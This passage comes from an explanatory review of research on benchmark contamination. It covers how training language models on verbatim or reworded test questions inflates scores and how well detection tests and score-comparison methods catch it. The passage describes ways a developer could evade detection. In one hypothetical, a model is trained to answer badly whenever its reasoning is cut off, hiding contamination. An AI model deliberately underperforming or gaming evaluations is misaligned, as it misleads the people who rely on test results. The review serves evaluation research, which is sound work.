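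The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks after five exposures. "Seen" is the half included in the training data, and "unseen" is the half left out.

| Model | Seen, clean model | Seen, verbatim | Seen, reworded | Unseen, clean model | Unseen, verbatim | Unseen, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 92.7% | 64.0% | 53.8% | 63.3% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.3% | 95.4% | 56.5% | 40.1% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
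| Phi-2 | 43.0% | 85.6% | 58.1% | 41.5% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 61.6% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 59.0% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 54.9% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 65.7% |

Rewording gives up most of the gain. On the seen half, verbatim copies added about 36 points on average and reworded ones about 13. For Llama the gains were 38 and 9. (The verbatim figures for Phi-3-small are oddly low because its accuracy on ARC-Challenge collapsed after that training.)

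A nine-point gain can still make cheating worthwhile. Among the clean models, Llama ranked second on these questions, well behind Phi-3-small. Training on reworded questions would have put it first, ahead of the clean Phi-3-small.

The gain also varied widely between benchmarks. Nearly all of Llama's gain came from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, where it rose by 16 and 14 points. On MMLU it went from 62.9% to 64.5%, which is within the margin of error. Mistral rose from 9.1% to 48.6% on GSM8K, while Phi-3.5-mini did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than its clean copy. A developer who tried this could not be sure of a higher score on any particular benchmark.

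### What the tests detected

Dekoninck and colleagues ran seven tests based on loss or perplexity, each applied to one question at a time. Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens, had a true positive rate of 36.9% at a 5% false positive rate when Llama had trained on five verbatim copies. After five reworded copies, the true positive rate was 5.1%, about what guessing would give.

If a model trained on 500 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions verbatim, Min-K% would correctly flag about 184 of them and wrongly flag 25 of the others. If the model trained on reworded versions instead, Min-K% would flag about 25 questions from each group, so flagged questions would be no more likely than unflagged ones to have been used in training.

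The other tests did no better. The one that did best on verbatim copies compares a question's perplexity with and without example questions in the prompt. Its score fell from 39.6% on those copies to 5.1% on reworded data. None of the seven tests exceeded 7.5% on reworded data for any of the five models.

That 7.5% may not be pure noise. The test that produced it compares a model's loss with a reference model's, and it scored between 5.9% and 7.5% on reworded data for all five models. In the 1,000-question example, 7.5% means about 37 correct flags and 25 false ones. The test is therefore useless for judging single questions, but as Shihab and colleagues point out, weak signals can add up over a benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues did not try combining them, so their results don't show whether a pooled version of the test would detect reworded training.

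Verbatim training sometimes went undetected too. Five exact copies raised Phi-3.5-mini's score on the seen half by 28 points, yet no test detected more than 7.5% of those questions. A single verbatim exposure raised Llama's score from 55.1% to 76.6%, a much larger gain than five reworded copies gave, and Min-K% detected only 11.7%. Detection may be low partly because this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to produce the answer given the question, which, as Dekoninck and colleagues note, does little to make it memorise the question.

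The tests in this experiment were not designed to detect rewordings. Dekoninck and colleagues classified all the tests they reviewed that work without the training data as assuming verbatim copies, except Min-K%, because its inventors had seen it withstand some paraphrasing. Other researchers have since designed tests with reworded data in mind, and this experiment does not provide evidence against them.

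Dekoninck and colleagues also left out detection tests that rely on the order of the questions or the name of the benchmark, arguing that preparing data for fine-tuning removes both. The argument is sound for their setup, but their claim to evade all current detection therefore rests partly on reasoning instead of measurement.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to large commercial models. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could increase both the gain from reworded questions and the traces they leave. The contamination came only during fine-tuning, with no further training afterwards. A developer who put the same text into pretraining would probably see a smaller effect on the score, because the model would then train on so much other text.

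### Two checks on the whole benchmark

Dekoninck and colleagues also tried two methods that give a verdict on a benchmark as a whole.

DPCC resembles the neighbour comparison, and people have used it on models from a public leaderboard. A reference model writes several altered versions of each question, and the tester measures how often the suspected model has a higher perplexity on an altered version than on the original. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model scoring above 0.85 counts as contaminated.

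For Llama on GSM8K, the score was 0.14 for the clean model, 0.82 after training on five verbatim copies and 0.12 after training on five reworded ones. A lower threshold would have detected the verbatim training but missed the reworded training. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, all of Llama's scores were below 0.1, whatever it had trained on.

The full results from Dekoninck and colleagues show that the threshold of 0.85 flags every model except Llama and Phi-3-small, although they remark that it flags none. It correctly flags Phi-2, which scored 0.99 on GSM8K after verbatim training. It also flags the clean copy of Mistral, which scored 0.89, and this is either a false alarm or a trace of something in Mistral's original training. No fixed threshold could work for all these models, because the clean scores on GSM8K alone ranged from 0.14 to 0.89.

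CleanEval is more ambitious and tries to correct the score. It rewords the benchmark and grades the model on the new version, so that memorised wording no longer helps. The published description omits some steps, so Dekoninck and colleagues built their own variant. The clean Llama scored about the same on both versions, 55.1% and 54.8%. The model trained on five verbatim copies dropped from 92.7% to 82.1%. A tester could take that drop as a warning, but the corrected score was still 27 points too high.

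The model trained on reworded questions scored 64.0% on the original benchmark and 63.5% on CleanEval's reworded version. It had learned the answers independently of the exact wording, so rewording the questions again barely changed its score. CleanEval didn't correct the score or give testers a reason to suspect it.

### When the tester has the training data

A tester who can read the training data can catch simple rewording with the right filter. The LLM Decontaminator flagged more than 97% of GPT-4's rewordings. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 change the questions' background story, names and numbers as well. The LLM Decontaminator flagged 12% to 50% of these versions, depending on the benchmark, and a search for shared eight-word sequences flagged under 1%.

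They trained the five models only on rewritten questions that passed both filters. With five exposures, accuracy on the seen half rose by about 7 points on average, and by 3 points for Llama. But accuracy on the unseen half also rose by about 6 points, so hardly any of the gain was specific to the questions whose rewritten versions the models had trained on.

This makes it doubtful that the heavy rewriting was still contamination. If a problem about 16 duck eggs becomes one about 40 train tickets, the answer changes too, and the result is a new problem of the same kind. Yang and colleagues had found pairs of GSM8K problems that differ in little more than names and numbers, and left open whether to count them as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues count data as contamination only if it leaks some signal about the benchmark's stored answers, and many of the heavily rewritten problems may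 not. A developer who trains on such data evades the filter but loses most of the benefit of having the test questions.

### Why a "clean subset" can still be inflated

Many developers respond to a leak by reporting accuracy only on the remaining questions, the "clean subset". The "unseen" columns in the table above show how inflated that accuracy can still be.

Suppose that 500 questions of a 1,000-question benchmark leaked verbatim and that the model behaves like Llama after five exposures. It scores 78.0% on the full benchmark. If the developer finds and drops every leaked question, the model scores 63.3% on the remaining 500, while the clean model scores only 53.8% on them. Dropping the leaked half removes most of the inflation but leaves nearly 10 points.

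A string filter removes none of the leaked questions if they were reworded. The developer then reports 61.2% for the whole benchmark, compared with 54.4% for the clean model, and can truthfully say that the filter found no overlap.

Leaking a very small part of a benchmark may be enough to raise scores on the rest. In a smaller experiment with Phi-2, Dekoninck and colleagues included only 5% of each benchmark in the training data, once. Reworded questions raised accuracy on the other 95% of GSM8K from 24.9% to 37.3%, while verbatim questions raised it only to 25.3%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that rewording forces a model to learn something more general. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 rewrote the answers as well as the questions, so Phi-2 also trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model.

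Spiesberger and colleagues found the same spillover in newer models. They fine-tuned models on ordinary data mixed with reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning. The reworded mysteries made up 5% of the examples. On the held-out mysteries, the contaminated models scored higher than clean ones: 62.4% against 51.0% for Olmo 3, 68.9% against 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3.5. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from the clean model getting worse late in training.

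Training on reworded test questions may raise scores only by making a model familiar with the type of question. Questions from one benchmark share a format, a typical answer length and a small set of solution methods, which a model could learn just as well from similar questions outside the test set. Palavalli and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 Large, an old and small model. For each version that they trained on test data before a final round of fine-tuning, they trained a counterpart on the same amount of similar data from outside the test set. On summarisation and question answering, the two mostly did about equally well. Only fine-tuning directly on the test set gave a clear advantage.

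Dekoninck and colleagues had no such counterpart, because their clean models were trained on general instruction data instead of the benchmark questions. Some of their results look like the effect of practice. On ARC-Challenge, training on reworded questions raised Phi-3.5-mini from 54.4% to 85.3% on the seen half and from 54.8% to 82.7% on the unseen half. They graded this benchmark by checking which option shared the most wording with the model's answer, so a model could score higher by learning to phrase its answers like the options.

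Subtracting the gain on the unseen half from the gain on the seen half gives a rough estimate of how much the models learned about the particular questions. For reworded data with five exposures, the difference is about 4 points for Llama and 6 on average, roughly half of the total gain. A developer might have achieved the rest honestly by training on similar questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to rule out practice as an explanation by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR. Its score barely changed. However, they had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the data they searched, so even the most similar texts were poor practice material.

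Whichever explanation is right, a clean subset does not show what the model would have scored without the leak. If practice explains the gain, the score may still accurately measure how well the model does on that type of question, while being a poor measure of the broader ability the benchmark is meant to test.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field and treating a rise in only one of the two as suspicious. The comparison is informative only if the model can do the second benchmark at all. The second benchmark they chose for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before and after training. For MBPP they used HumanEval, and training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so a tester following the recommendation would have found nothing suspicious.

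## Experiments that contaminate reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers usually turn an ordinary model into one in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked solutions, which often come from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

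A tester who suspects contamination has only the benchmark's questions and final answers. For the duck egg problem, the tester has a few sentences and the number 18, but the developer may have trained the model on several hundred words of reasoning that leads to 18. Developers seldom publish this text, so the tester can't measure the model's loss on it.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Han Wang, Haoyu Li and colleagues contaminated models with half of each of six benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics, and ran ten detection tests on the models. In place of the missing text, they ran most of the tests on the models' own answers, eight per question. This assumes that a model is more confident when it reasons about a question it trained on.

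Testing the answers worked much better than testing the wording of the questions. LiRA, which compares the suspected model's probabilities with a reference model's, had an AUROC of 89.1% on the answers and 47.5% on the questions. This is probably because such fine-tuning does little to make a model memorise the question, which is how Dekoninck and colleagues explained their own low detection rates.

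### Contamination followed by reinforcement learning

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, during supervised fine-tuning by mixing repeated solutions to the member questions with ordinary worked solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on other maths questions, after removing any that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC over the six benchmarks.

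| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After a short run | After a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| CDD | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Verbatim continuation | 52.8% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| Neighbours | 50.7% | 50.4% | 49.2% |

The loss test and Min-K% detected the contamination fairly well at first but fell to chance level after reinforcement learning. The two output-based tests, CDD and verbatim continuation, were close to chance from the start, so their accuracy had little room to fall. CDD checks for near-identical answers, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model rarely repeats an exact sequence when its answers are long chains of reasoning.

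The higher scores mostly remained after the short run of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy was 38.4% after clean fine-tuning, 47.2% after contaminated fine-tuning and 45.6% after the contaminated model had also gone through that run. Wang and colleagues report the difference between the first and last figures, an inflation of 7.1 points. A fairer comparison is with a clean model that went through the same reinforcement learning and scored 40.5%, which gives an inflation of 5 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the same comparison gives 6.3 points.

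So the model had not simply forgotten the benchmark. Four further rounds of supervised fine-tuning on clean data also did not hide the contamination, so the weaker detection must come from something about reinforcement learning itself rather than from more training in general.

### Why the difference between seen and unseen questions shrinks

Loss-based tests need a gap between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues define it over the model's correct answers:

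gap = average loss on correct answers to non-members − average loss on correct answers to members

In a hypothetical example, reinforcement learning lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.21 on non-members and from 0.30 to 0.20 on members. The model has become more confident about both groups, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.01, so a tester can no longer separate them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the catching up to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model, in order to keep training stable. A model's correct answers to unseen questions vary more than its answers to seen ones, and more of them are low-probability flukes. Clipping mainly reduces the influence of these flukes, so typical correct answers have more influence on training and the loss on unseen questions falls faster.

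They checked this by switching clipping off. With the usual method, the AUROC of the loss test fell from 75.5% to 61.3%, but without clipping it fell only to 73.3%. A second method gave 57.6% with clipping and 74.4% without. A third, which has no clipping and fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, gave 77.5%.

Training without clipping can become unstable, and Wang and colleagues stopped any run before the model collapsed, so some of the unclipped runs may have been shorter. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the third method still left the loss test at 73.4% after the longer run.

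The ablation is better evidence than the accompanying mathematical argument. The derivation assumes reinforcement learning on both the members and non-members of the benchmark, whereas the main experiment used other questions. The derivation also relies on plausible but unproven assumptions about which terms are larger for non-members.

### How much detection survives

LiRA still had an AUROC of 80% after the short run and 72% after the longer one, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The test is also fairly practical, since anyone can download the reasoning model used as the reference in these experiments.

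The averages also give a lot of weight to very small benchmarks. The two AIME sets, from an American mathematics competition, have 30 questions each, 15 members and 15 non-members. On a set of that size, random guessing would give an AUROC between 29% and 71% in 19 cases out of 20. Each AIME set still counts as much in the average as OlympiadBench, which has 674 questions.

This matters most for the Llama model, where LiRA appears to fall from 87.3% to 63.6%. On AIME 2024 it fell from 93.8% to 41.1%, but its average on the three largest benchmarks fell only from 77.6% to 69.5%. The loss test's decline on Qwen is more robust. On the same three benchmarks, it fell from 70.0% to 59.1%, and then to 52.5% after the longer run.

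Model size may also matter. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest tested, the short run reduced LiRA's score only from 88.4% to 84.6% and the loss test's from 80.0% to 70.3%. The type of question also made a difference. On MMLU-Pro questions in subjects such as law and history, the loss test's score fell only from 93.7% to 88.7% after reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues expect that much longer training would eventually defeat every existing test. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters for longer, its accuracy rose further and LiRA's score dropped from 91.5% to near guessing, but they report that result only for the three smallest benchmarks. Their expectation is plausible, because even this longer run was short compared with those behind some open reasoning models. It is not known whether LiRA would also fail on a large model after a full-length run.

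### Contamination as the last training step

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on only the member questions with worked solutions, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives average accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and the AUROC of the two detection tests that had done best earlier.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | LiRA | Loss |
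|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 65.6% | 60.2% |

LiRA averaged 58.7% on the three smaller models and 60.4% on all four. It did worst on the 7B Qwen model, which had also gained the least from the training. Mixing ordinary solutions into the data further reduced the benefit of cheating. The 8B Llama model gained about 7 points instead of 12, and the 7B Qwen model scored slightly lower than before.

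Wang and colleagues found that the model's confidence rose by a similar amount for members and non-members when they compared it before and after. They conclude that a strong reasoning model learns methods from the worked solutions and applies them to similar questions it has never seen. A test for memorisation then detects no difference between the two halves of the benchmark, because both are familiar to the model.

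This would fit the earlier experiments with reworded questions, in which training on half of a benchmark also raised accuracy on the other half. But Wang and colleagues report one score per benchmark, not one per half, so this explanation is untested. If accuracy rose mainly on the members, the models did memorize something specific that the tests didn't detect. The shared rise in confidence might also come partly from style, because a single stronger model wrote the worked solutions.

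This kind of contamination does leave some evidence. On Minerva Math, a benchmark with 272 questions, random guessing would rarely exceed 57%, and LiRA reached between 59% and 69% on all four models. A tester might be able to detect contamination by combining this signal over the whole benchmark, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

Detection was clearly better on questions that need less reasoning. Min-K% reached 76% on the law, history and similar parts of MMLU-Pro for the contaminated model with 14 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, no reported test exceeded 62% on either of the two models tried.

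### Tests for questions used in reinforcement learning

A developer could also include the benchmark in the reinforcement learning data. The model gets the questions and a reward for each correct final answer, but no solution to copy. This brought little benefit in Wang and colleagues' short runs. After clean fine-tuning, adding the member questions to reinforcement learning changed the final score from 40.5% to 39.7% for Qwen and from 35.4% to 37.6% for Llama.

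Loss-based tests are a poor fit for this stage because the training doesn't directly raise the probability of any fixed text. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representation to Readout* that such training can change a model's behaviour on the questions it used without a matching improvement in probability-based tests.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, proposed a test for a different trace of contamination. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's reasoning to a few rewarded paths, and they expected this narrowing to be strongest for questions in the training set. In their test, Self-Critique, the tester collects the model's most likely solution, shows it to the model and asks for a different one. A model that learned a rewarded path for the question should tend to repeat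 it.

To compare the two solutions, the tester computes the entropy at every token, which measures how undecided the model was about what to write next:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v

If the model is certain of the next token, H is 0. If it hesitates equally between two tokens, H is 0.69. Each solution gives a sequence of such values, E₁ and E₂, and the score is

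score = cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × length of the shorter solution / length of the longer one

A high score means the model was uncertain at much the same points both times, which suggests it followed the same path. The test needs grey-box access, but the probabilities of the three most likely tokens are nearly enough.

Tao and colleagues added questions from two AIME sets and two kinds of logic puzzle to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. Self-Critique averaged 70% on one model and 64% on the other, while perplexity averaged 51% and 53%. The AIME sets again had only 30 questions each, and the puzzle sets had 100.

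On GSM8K, their largest test set with 1,319 questions, the AUROC was 59% for a very small model. It rose to 88% when they kept only the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of having appeared in the model's pretraining data. Earlier exposure seems to make later contamination harder to detect, which is a problem for testing old public benchmarks.

### Similar answers and internal signals

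Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, looked for the same narrowing with black-box access. They found that after reinforcement learning, a model's answers to a training question usually fall into a few clusters, often two to four. CDD may fail at this stage because it misses answers that resemble each other but differ from the one recorded answer.

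The Min-kNN Distance test collects 32 of a model's answers to a question. For each answer, it finds the edit distance to the most similar other answer and divides it by the length of the longer of the two. It then averages the ten smallest results. A low average suggests that the model trained on the question.

The test's AUROC averaged 70% on eight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions before testing, the AUROC on one model fell only from 72% to 71%. Rewording a benchmark before using it in reinforcement learning would therefore probably not be enough to evade this test, although they reworded only the test questions, not the training data.

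Part of the 70% may come from differences in difficulty and style between members and non-members rather than from training. Four of the eight models were public releases, for which the members came from the published training sets and most non-members from hard competition benchmarks. Plain perplexity averaged 67% on these four models but only 53% on the other four, where Zhang and colleagues had controlled the contamination themselves. Min-kNN Distance averaged 72% on the public models and 68% on the controlled ones, and the 68% is the better guide to how well it detects training.

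Those four controlled cases used the same puzzles and the same two starting models as the earlier experiment by Tao and colleagues. Self-Critique averaged 66% in the earlier experiment but 50% in the later one, which is no better than guessing. Differences in training may explain this, but a tester couldn't rely on a method whose results vary so much between laboratories.

A tester with white-box access can examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a question and compares the resulting change in the model's internal representation with the change for similar questions. The idea is that a model depends more heavily on a question's exact details if it has memorised the question.

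LaRA reached an AUROC of 80%, 63% and 54% on three released models, compared with 44%, 70% and 42% for Self-Critique. Each result comes from 30 members and 30 non-members, and guessing can easily score anywhere from 35% to 65% on a set of that size. Only LaRA's 80% is well above that range, and even that result is uncertain because all the non-members came from the 2026 AIME and the members came from other sources.

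Reinforcement learning can also weaken signs of contamination in a model's internal state. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise examples seen in training from the internal state of their contaminated Qwen model. It reached 66% before reinforcement learning and 51% after.

Self-Critique, Min-kNN Distance and LaRA have not yet been shown to detect the contamination in Wang and colleagues' experiments. These methods are designed to detect questions used in reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues put the benchmark into supervised fine-tuning, where it raised scores most. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested detection on a model fine-tuned on worked solutions from another reasoning model. Min-kNN Distance reached 76%, but the members and non-members again came from different sources, and plain perplexity reached 70%.

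The developers in these trials also weren't trying to pass the tests. All three tests depend on reinforcement learning affecting a model's responses to seen questions more than to unseen ones, and a developer who wanted to pass might find a way to reduce that difference. Ordinary measures to keep answers varied may not be enough. Min-kNN Distance still achieved an AUROC of 72% on a model trained with a form of reinforcement learning that deliberately encourages exploration.

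### Releasing intermediate checkpoints

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the contamination happened before reinforcement learning, a tester could examine the copy from just before that stage. In their experiment with Qwen, testing that copy would have given LiRA an AUROC of 89% instead of 80% or 72%, and the loss test 75% instead of 61% or 51%.

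Earlier copies of a model also serve as reference models. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can make the trace of the fine-tuning data easier to distinguish. Testers often can't make this comparison because many developers release only the final model, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

If contamination happens in the last training step, an earlier checkpoint would contain no trace of the benchmark. But outsiders could still use that checkpoint to see that a short final step had raised an 8B model's score by 12 points, and the developer would then have to explain the increase.

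Checkpoints would help most against negligent developers. A dishonest developer could leave out the checkpoint that reveals the contamination, or train a clean model and present it as an earlier stage of the contaminated one. To rule out such a substitution, a tester would need to verify that the published checkpoints came from the same training run.

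## Tests that compare scores on old and new questions

A developer who rewords a benchmark or adds reinforcement learning can weaken the traces that contamination leaves in a model's probabilities and answers. But the developer has to keep the higher score, since that is the reason for cheating. Score-comparison tests therefore compare that score with the model's results on new questions.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, who had helped show how easily rewording evades detection, proposed such a test in *ConStat* (2024). *ConStat* defines contamination by its effect, as a score that is inflated relative to other models and doesn't carry over to similar questions. Under this definition, a score can be contaminated even if no question leaked. For example, a developer might train many versions of a model and release the one that happens to do best on the benchmark. Bean and colleagues warn that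 a whole field can also overfit a popular benchmark in good faith, by keeping the techniques that work on it.

### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

If the new questions were harder than the old ones, a plain comparison of scores would make every honest model look like a cheat. ConStat therefore grades a set of other models on both the original benchmark and a reference benchmark, and matches the scores by rank. If the tenth-best score is 50% on the reference benchmark and 40% on the original, then a model with 50% on the reference benchmark should get about 40% on the original. The estimated inflation for a model M is

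inflation(M) = S(M) − H(R(M))

Here S(M) is the model's score on the original benchmark, R(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, and H converts a reference score into the original score at the same rank. In an example from the paper, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. Its actual score on the original is 72%, so the inflation is 35 points.

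ConStat gets H by fitting a smooth curve through the matched scores. To check whether chance could explain the gap, it repeatedly resamples both the questions and the comparison models at random and recalculates the inflation each time. Dekoninck and colleagues treat a resulting p-value below 0.05 as detection.

The reference benchmark determines what the test can detect. Reworded versions of the old questions expose a model that memorised the original wording. New questions of the same kind, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote for these experiments, also expose a model that learned the answers independently of the wording. A different benchmark for the same ability, such as MathQA for GSM8K, can in principle expose a model that only learned one benchmark's style.

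### What ConStat detected

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 and Phi-2, in 70 ways on half of a benchmark, and discarded nine runs whose training loss spiked at the end. With new questions as the reference, ConStat flagged 98% of the remaining models. The best earlier test flagged 71%, even though its threshold had been set using questions known to be clean.

The table shows some of the GSM8K results, in percentage points. The measured gap is a model's score on the half it trained on minus its score on the other half. "Light" training means a single pass, with the benchmark questions mixed into ordinary data.

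| Training | Measured gap | ConStat, reworded reference | ConStat, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, verbatim | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, reworded | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, reworded, light | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |
| Phi-2, reworded | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-2, reworded, light | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |

Using reworded questions for the comparison does not detect training on reworded test questions at all, for the same reason that CleanEval failed. Using new questions detects this training in every case, including the one where the gap was only six points.

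The 98% figure doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in this experiment was contaminated. The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from simulations with artificial models, in which ConStat's p-values were well calibrated.

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested released models. Compared with results on new questions, Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K and Llama-3-70B's score on ARC-Challenge each appeared inflated by 8 points. The top three 7B models on a public leaderboard each scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K. Thousands of models compete on that leaderboard, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that selection for high scores could explain the result. ConStat can't distinguish the effect of such selection from that of leaked questions. *EvalSafetyGap* describes the method as statistical rather than causal, and notes that it needs a defensible reference benchmark.

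When the reference is a different benchmark, a difference in format can make a score look inflated. Phi-2 appeared inflated by 39 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA, probably because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the MathQA format required an immediate multiple-choice answer.

ConStat also measures score inflation only relative to the comparison models. If those models are all contaminated to a similar degree, a developer can contaminate its own model up to that level without ConStat detecting it.

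### Cutting off the reasoning

Comparing scores fails to detect contamination when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets, because it can work out the answers in writing whether or not it remembers them. Lan and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had disclosed training it on GSM8K's training questions. It correctly answered 95.8% of a sample of those questions and 96.2% of new versions with different numbers.

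The Zero-CoT Probe tests a model by making it answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it would normally write out first. With an open model, the tester starts the response with the words that introduce a final answer and has the model complete it. With a closed model, the tester can only instruct it to give just the answer. A model that has memorised a link from question to answer should still often be right. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 42.3% on reworded GSM8K questions and 33.2% on the versions with new numbers.

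The comparison is necessary because some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down. For each benchmark question, one language model writes a reference question with a different story and different numbers of similar size, and two other models check the answer. In one benchmark question, a 12-inch stack of six books has 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages. In the reference version, a 15-inch stack of five notebooks has 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270 and having memorised "160" doesn't help.

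Five students compared 200 pairs of original and renumbered questions and rated 187 pairs as equally difficult. This suggests that both versions require similar steps, but it is weaker evidence that the arithmetic is equally hard for a model that must answer without working through those steps. Scores on uncontaminated questions are better evidence. On GSM1k, a newer set written to resemble GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math without reasoning scored 23.3% on the original questions and 22.2% on the renumbered versions.

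Besides accuracy, Lan and colleagues measured how often the model's immediate answer matched the one it gave after reasoning. For open models, they also used the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of the correct answer and to the whole answer. These probabilities give a clear result with fewer questions, but they require grey-box access.

For each measure, they calculate a one-sided p-value for the difference between the two sets and convert it into a score called Contamination Confidence:

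B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p is below 1/e, and otherwise B = 1

confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the result favours contamination over no contamination. The confidence score is therefore the highest probability of contamination that the result could justify for someone who started out thinking contamination was as likely as not. The score is 0.5 when there is no evidence, 0.71 when the p-value is 0.05 (a B of about 2.5), and 0.98 when the p-value is 0.001.

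Lan and colleagues also present the confidence as a measure of how severe the contamination is, which is misleading because it depends heavily on the number of questions. In one of their experiments, a 10-point gap in accuracy gave a confidence of 0.58 with 50 questions and 1.00 with 1,000.

### Results on reworded training data

To test the probe on evasive contamination, Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six reworded versions of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. They trained Qwen3-8B the same way on questions about physics, chemistry, business and finance. Both models learned first from worked solutions and then through reinforcement learning. Their normal scores rose on the half they had trained on and stayed about the same on the other half.

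The probe detected the contamination in both models, with confidence close to 1 on all four measures. On the untrained halves, confidence stayed between 0.50 and 0.64. When Lan and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math model without reasoning on 1,000 Omni-MATH questions, it got 26.7% of the originals right and 16.7% of the renumbered versions.

This result is much better than those of the perplexity-based tests on reworded data, although the method of writing reference questions works only for problems that contain numbers. The test also produced a result for a closed model, GPT-4o, which scored 38.0% on the original questions of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32.9% on the renumbered ones, giving a confidence of 0.98. The newer GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference, and Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion about its training data from that.

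### A developer who trains on renumbered questions

Lan and colleagues keep their reference questions private, so an adaptive developer can't train on them directly. But the developer can make their own versions of the benchmark questions with different numbers and hope that training on these also raises scores on the hidden versions. To simulate this, Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three reworded and three renumbered versions of each question in part of their mixed set. Without reasoning, the model still scored higher on the originals (39.2%) than on the hidden reference questions (28.6%), and the confidence based on accuracy was 0.99.

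This attack was worth trying, but it was fairly weak. Half of the training versions still had the original numbers and answers, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The experiment covered only one model and one mixture.

The experiment also doesn't test a developer who trains a model to answer badly whenever someone interrupts its reasoning. Such a model would do badly on both sets of questions, which would hide the gap without affecting its normal score. The developer of a closed model also controls whether users can suppress its reasoning at all. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction to answer directly may become less effective on future closed models.

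### Does passing require real ability?

Lan and colleagues argue that a developer who trains a model to answer the hidden questions as well as the originals isn't cheating, because the model has learned to solve the problems and deserves its score. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly argue that a developer could evade ConStat only by making improvements that generalise.

The comparison works only if the reference questions are new to the model. Private questions help, but the paper by Lan and colleagues includes the full instructions for generating them. Using those instructions, a developer can't guess the exact numbers but can produce any amount of very similar material. The questions also stop being secret once they are used to test a closed model.

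The reference questions also have to be equally hard, or the tester has to correct for the difference. If they are too easy, a cheating model can do well on both sets. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They edited each image so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign, and flagged any model that scored lower on the edited set. This method caught all their contaminated models, including those trained on reworded questions.

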